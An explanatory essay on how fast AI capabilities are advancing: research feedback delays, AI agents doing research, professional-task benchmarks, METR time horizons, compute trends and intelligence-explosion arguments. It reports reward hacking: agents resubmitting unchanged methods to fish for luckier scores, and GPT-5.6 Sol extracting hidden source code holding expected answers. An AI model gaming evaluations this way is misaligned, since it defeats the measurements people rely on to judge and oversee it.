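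Copies of an AI system in 100 firms could make 400 such decisions in less than five months and pool what they learned. But if an investment takes three years to pay off, the system would still wait three years for the first result. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, though the results could be used to train a successor. Governments have even less to learn from, since a country may reform its pension system only once in a generation, and other countries' reforms take place under different conditions.

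People often deal with slow feedback by measuring something that changes sooner. A school might judge a new teaching method by test scores at the end of term instead of the pupils' later careers. This works only if the early measure reliably predicts the later result. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. An American trial then compared two of these drugs with placebos. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking placebos. An AI system trained to suppress irregular heartbeats would have learned to recommend those drugs.

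### Experiments and the speed of a project

Laboratory experiments and clinical trials often give clear answers, but each one takes time, money and materials. Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster programming can speed up a software project, also applies here. If thinking takes up 80 per cent of a research project and AI makes it 100 times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8

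times faster. A ten-year project would still take about two years, almost all of it spent on experiments.

The calculation assumes that researchers still do the same experiments, but better thinking could make some of them unnecessary. If it halved the time spent on experiments, the project would be 1 / (0.1 + 0.008), or about 9 times faster. If it cut that time by 90%, the project would be about 36 times faster. In many projects, doing fewer experiments would therefore save more time than thinking even faster.

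Working out the shape of a protein in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes in a public database, and in 2020 it predicted many new ones nearly as accurately as experiments could measure them. Biologists can now often start from a prediction. But researchers had spent about 50 years filling that database, and few other fields have anything like it.

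Some experiments are hard to avoid. Suppose a new drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the reaction at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the reaction appears only after two years of use, the trial has to last at least that long. An AI system that understood the body well enough might predict the reaction, but people would need results from many earlier drugs before they could trust its predictions.

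It can also be hard to separate an AI system's contribution from the laboratory work behind it. Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. (Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions.) But a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. If so, Claude may still have supplied an important step, but any estimate of how long the discovery took should include those four years.

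### AI agents as researchers

Two studies from 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.8 on AI research with very different kinds of feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave it problems with a measurable target. Agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

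A method's score on each test of the behaviour was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average would be 63 per cent, but the geometric mean would be (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 43 per cent. A method that failed completely on any test scored zero overall, so the agents had little to gain from a trick that worked on only some tests. The best methods also improved results on tests the agents did not know about.

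Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method won on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Starting them from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

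The comparison strongly favoured the agents, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. It shows how much an agent can gain from a quick, reliable score, but not that the agents had better ideas. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs because the agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

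*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no target to maximise. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper on each question, and the original authors reviewed the agents' papers. Ordinary peer review would have been a weak test, because when NeurIPS sent some submissions to two committees, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

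The agents did all the programming and ran the experiments without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those in the original papers, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents stopped with more than half their budget unused.

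A lack of feedback does not fully explain these failures. The agents repeatedly asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later found, and none recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of designing a better study. Written criticism gives less guidance than a score, because a researcher has to work out what would fix the problem and whether to start again. Agents trained mostly on tasks with automatic checks may have had little practice at this, though the study did not test that explanation.

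Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or harness probably doesn't fully explain them. The standard was also high, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions. These agents did worse than successful researchers, but not necessarily worse than average ones, and both companies have since released stronger models.

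### A test of professional tasks

A benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a much wider range of work. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's creators, said they made it to check predictions that AI agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, including finance, law and manufacturing. More than 250 experts helped create the tasks, drawing on projects that had taken professionals days or weeks. Agents use ordinary computers with the software each task needs, and have at most five hours per attempt.

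OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, the best system in the paper, earned full marks on 24 per cent of the tasks in the public set. These tasks fall into three levels, and a few belong to more than one.

| Level | Tasks | Full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The average scores show that the agents often did part of a job. The value of partial work depends on the task. A report with one missing section may be worth finishing, but instructions that would crash a cutting tool into the metal are useless. For tasks like the second, the scoring program gives no marks if the work fails a basic check.

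Newer systems do considerably better. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, with full marks on 45.9 per cent of 122 public tasks, compared with 43.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are not directly comparable with the paper's, because the set of tasks has changed. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2 per cent on another Snorkel AI list, apparently for the earlier set. The change of tasks may explain about 5 points of the rise, but most of it seems to be real improvement.

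Sun and colleagues also found that about three quarters of the failures of one system, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, not from mistakes in carrying it out. Agents often wrote a quick program when a professional would have used the field's specialised software. This could be because much of the relevant know-how is missing from the text that models learn from, or because the agents are weak at using graphical software.

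The exam leaves out work whose quality is hard to check. Sun and colleagues give "design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because no program can decide whether the game is any good. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. The low scores come from tasks with unusually clear goals. A developer could train agents on similar tasks, using the program's checks as rewards, so scores may keep rising quickly. This training would do much less to improve an agent's ability to design a game that people enjoy.

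## How fast systems have passed human levels, and whether AI research will speed this up

A program that plays like a beginner today might pass the best human next year or decades from now. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI, has measured how long earlier programs took to cross the human range, from novice to best human performance on a task.

### Past and recent crossings

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 1957, a program was rated about 800, which is beginner level. In 2006, the program Rybka was rated 2902, while Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated person, was rated 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show which player is stronger overall. The 1957 starting date is uncertain because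 it comes from a diagram whose author gave no source.

AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance at Go, from beginner to champion. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were already better than beginners by 1987, and dates the end of the crossing to AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in 2017. AI Impacts (2020) found similarly long periods for draughts and for StarCraft, a computer war game.

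Image recognition progressed much faster. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

The table adds three recent cases from forecasting, programming contests and the ARC-AGI-3 games.

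| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Above the best human | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional level | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Metaculus forecasting | Well behind the Pros, 2024 | Level with the Pros, 2026 | About 2 years |
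| AtCoder heuristic contest | Second place, 2025 | First place, 2026 | 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Score of 0.5 per cent, March 2026 | Ahead of the human baseline on most levels, September 2026 | 6 months |

The old cases in the table start at beginner level, while a system that came second at AtCoder had already passed almost every programmer in the world. The table therefore doesn't show that the time needed to cross the range of human ability has fallen from half a century to a year. But the recent cases all involve general language models, whereas programmers spent five decades on chess alone.

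### The width of the human range

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both argued that the difference between a dull person and a genius is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and superintelligences. If so, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range should soon pass the top of it.

Chess does not fit this pattern well. Programs took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining about 2,100 rating points, or 43 a year. In the next 14 years, the best program's rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or 47 points a year. The pace hardly changed, so the crossing was slow because the human range in chess is wide. At 43 points a year, even going from a typical master at 2300 to the best human at 2850 takes 13 years. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different lists.

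How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability at a task depends on both the width of that range and the pace of improvement. A fast crossing may mean only that people differ little at the task, or that researchers measured a small part of the range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some tasks, researchers have compared machines only with experts, so nobody can say when the machines passed beginners or average people.

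The human scores can also come from very few people. AI Impacts based its untrained level for ImageNet on five people, whose accuracy ranged from 74 to 89 per cent, and its trained level on one person, who had an error rate of 5.1 per cent on 1,500 photographs. Chance alone would make that error rate vary by about √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or 0.6 percentage points. The network that scored better than this person in 2015 had an error rate of 4.5 per cent, so its lead was no larger than the chance variation.

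The choice of tasks also biases the record. Benchmark designers usually want tasks that current systems fail and future systems might pass, and they need tasks a computer can mark. AI systems tend to master such tasks quickly. A task that machines have not mastered has no end date, so it can't appear in a table of completed crossings.

In some fields, AI still looks far from passing human experts. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long, realistic tasks in 11 fields. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in fields such as biology, so the test is an imperfect measure of ability.

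### METR's time horizons

A time horizon puts many tasks on one scale by measuring their difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR first pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. It then has the AI system attempt each task about six times, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

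p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is h, the value of t at which p is one half. This horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

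| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a statistical error that had raised recent values by up to 20 per cent.

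The growth rate depends on the period measured. METR's first paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase per year. The January estimates put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, a 17-fold increase per year. Later estimates were mostly about four months, an eightfold increase per year.

In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so estimating it requires failures as well as successes. If a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumption that the success curve keeps its shape beyond them.

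Cheating can also change the result. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted runs with cheating as failures.

### Half the time and four times in five

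An employer may need more than a 50 per cent chance of success. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50 per cent figure. These two values imply that b, the steepness of the curve relating success rate to task length, is about 0.6. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the model's 95 per cent horizon would be about five minutes. METR does not publish such figures because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

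A model's chance of success can vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kinds of task a model can do may therefore get much more reliable work from it than the 50 per cent figure suggests.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with full instructions and a program that can mark the result. The professionals who were timed on them were new to the projects, so they probably took longer than an employee who knew the project would. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similar, but the horizons differed greatly.

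In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If this trend held, models would be able to finish tasks that take a working year (50 weeks, or 5.6 doublings) 20 months later, in the middle of 2028.

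The models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also rated philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast based on the main trend therefore applies to tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and it may be of little use for predicting when a system could choose and direct a year of research.

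### Horizons on companies' own research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these horizons with success rates inside AI companies. From data that Google and OpenAI published, he calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

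Part of this gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the projects. Naam notes that someone who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast. If so, messier tasks and other differences would account for the remaining factor of three or four. Employees also give agents some assignments that are ambiguous or impossible. If 15 per cent were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam allowed for this in his figure for OpenAI, but the size of the correction is uncertain.

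He also argues that real horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) help explain why people disagree about this.

| Human time for the research task | Agents' success, March 2026 | Agents' success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the two groups of tasks take three and six hours on average, a curve like METR's through these points gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The calculation extrapolates far from two points, though the 17-minute figure is close to Naam's. It suggests that OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

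Success also varied by type of work, and an average horizon does not show this variation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

### Compute, spending and price

Much of the progress has come from larger training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers of leading models had increased their training computation four- to fivefold each year since 2010. Better algorithms also contributed, and Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the same year that they had halved the computation needed for a given performance in language modelling about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year. Together, these rates are equivalent to increasing training computation roughly 13-fold every year.

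The price of a given ability has fallen even faster than you might expect from these figures. OpenAI estimated a 40-fold fall a year, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. More recently, 11 weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than the older model on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the price per token fell by 20 per cent, so most of the saving must have come from needing fewer tokens.

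Progress remains expensive despite falling prices, because companies spend the savings on larger models and heavier use. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Revenue has helped pay for this. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

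A cost that grows 2.4-fold a year rises about a thousandfold in eight years. Investors could not keep paying for such growth indefinitely, so progress would eventually slow unless researchers found improvements faster. AI systems might do this research.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could speed up their own improvement. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

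The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that the argument must also assume that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionately larger improvement. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last, on some suitable scale, then after 50 generations the machines are 117 times as capable as the first. But if the first improvement is 10 per cent and each later improvement is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

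Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", his term for how hard further improvement is. When the system does the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence that recalcitrance would not rise that fast, since modest changes to primate brains had large effects.

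The economist Robin Hanson has debated this with Yudkowsky since 2008. Hanson thinks useful abilities come from a vast number of separate tools and facts that many people develop, so one project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. The close race among today's AI companies supports him on this point, but progress could still speed up at all of them together.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) applies Bostrom's fraction to prediction. It objects that a program can improve its predictions by rewriting itself only until it makes the best use of its data and hardware, after which it needs more of both. Such a limit must exist, but algorithms kept getting more efficient for years after the paper appeared, so programs at the time were evidently far from it.

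In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had found that the computer industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Thorstad also noted that steady improvement in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has required exponential growth in computing power.

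Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because the amount of research would also grow. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, over roughly four decades, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. If AI systems had done the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, the extra effort would easily have made up for the greater difficulty. But progress could not have sped up without limit, because chip factories take years to build.

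### A model of the returns to research

Economists measure this balance with a number usually called r, which is how many times the software's capability doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its capability, on a fixed stock of computers.

For capability to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but the researchers are now twice as fast. Dividing one by the other shows that each doubling takes

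2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, this is 0.89, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, it is 1.35, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The boundary is r = 1.

The next table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 43 months | About 13 years |
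| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable, meaning it does as much research as a thousand copies of the original. With r = 1.2, the tenth doubling comes only 11 months sooner than it would at a constant pace. An intelligence explosion might therefore be hard to notice at first, and its speed would depend almost as much on the length of the first doubling as on r.

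Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, but above 1 in several other areas of software. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range is wide partly because companies do not publish how much research they do, and partly because there is no agreed way to count it. Leading companies also increased their staff and computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. Even if an explosion began with r above 1, it would eventually end, because r would have to fall as software approached the limit of what its hardware can do.

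### Whether experiments would hold research back

The model assumes that thinking is the only thing research needs. AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and faster thinking does not provide more of them. A simple way to include this is

research speed = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

where L is the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments, both compared with their starting levels. If labour grows tenfold and computing power stays the same, research goes 1.8 times as fast. With unlimited labour it would still go only twice as fast. In this version, no value of r would produce an explosion on a fixed stock of computers.

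Other versions let labour replace computing power more easily. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models and find faults before starting a long run. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used spending data from AI companies to try to settle whether labour can replace computing power. One analysis implied that it largely could. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the data implied that it hardly could.

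In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research into three steps. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He argues that Anthropic's recent progress has strengthened the case for every step. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Since growth in computing power had not sped up, Davidson concludes that the strictest versions of the argument that computing power is a bottleneck were wrong, though a limit might still appear later. For example, some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so researchers may be unable to discover them with small experiments.

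The formula above is a reason for some caution even about this. Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, the formula predicts that research would go 1.85 times as fast, almost exactly what METR found, and could never go more than twice as fast as before. If AI had made them only two or three times as productive, METR's result would be strong evidence against such a limit. Better measurements of individual productivity would therefore help settle the dispute.

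Davidson now thinks an explosion is more likely than he once did, but still "far from inevitable". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times as fast even without an explosion.

### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By Amdahl's law, even if the work Claude led had taken no time, the whole process would have been only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the rest.

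At that time Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

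Outside researchers were also cautious in September. Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for an explosion. A paper by 22 researchers tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The most detailed evidence came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and examining results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

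The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

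The baseline may also exaggerate the change, since METR thought growth between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 1.3 times the baseline, a rate of 1.9 times the baseline would be less than 1.5 times the normal pace. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Catching up is easier than leading, because a company can aim for abilities that others have already shown are possible.

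METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both claims could be partly true, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without increasing its training compute any faster.

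Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR took no payment but depended on Anthropic for access, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as an effective check on the company. But METR had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about AI research, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

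METR also considered the newer claim of 12-fold productivity very weak evidence, because it came from informal polls on the company's messaging system. OpenAI asked its researchers a more revealing question: what would they give up to keep their best coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 people without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the companies differ, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 shows how much such estimates depend on how the question is worded.

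### Signs from OpenAI and the forecasters' response

OpenAI has also seen faster progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it using log-perplexity, the average penalty a model receives when it predicts the next token. This was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Small gains in prediction can evidently bring large gains in ability, though nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

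Pachocki wrote that the score had improved much faster in 2026, but attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. He thought many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. In September, OpenAI had cautioned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as measures such as its researchers' code output, because research has many other bottlenecks.

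METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the assessment and it had little confidence in this conclusion. Many forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the well-known forecast *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research that year at somewhat less than half. The blogger's earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the public record alone does not clearly show an acceleration. Without the unreleased models, the data would also fit one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress.
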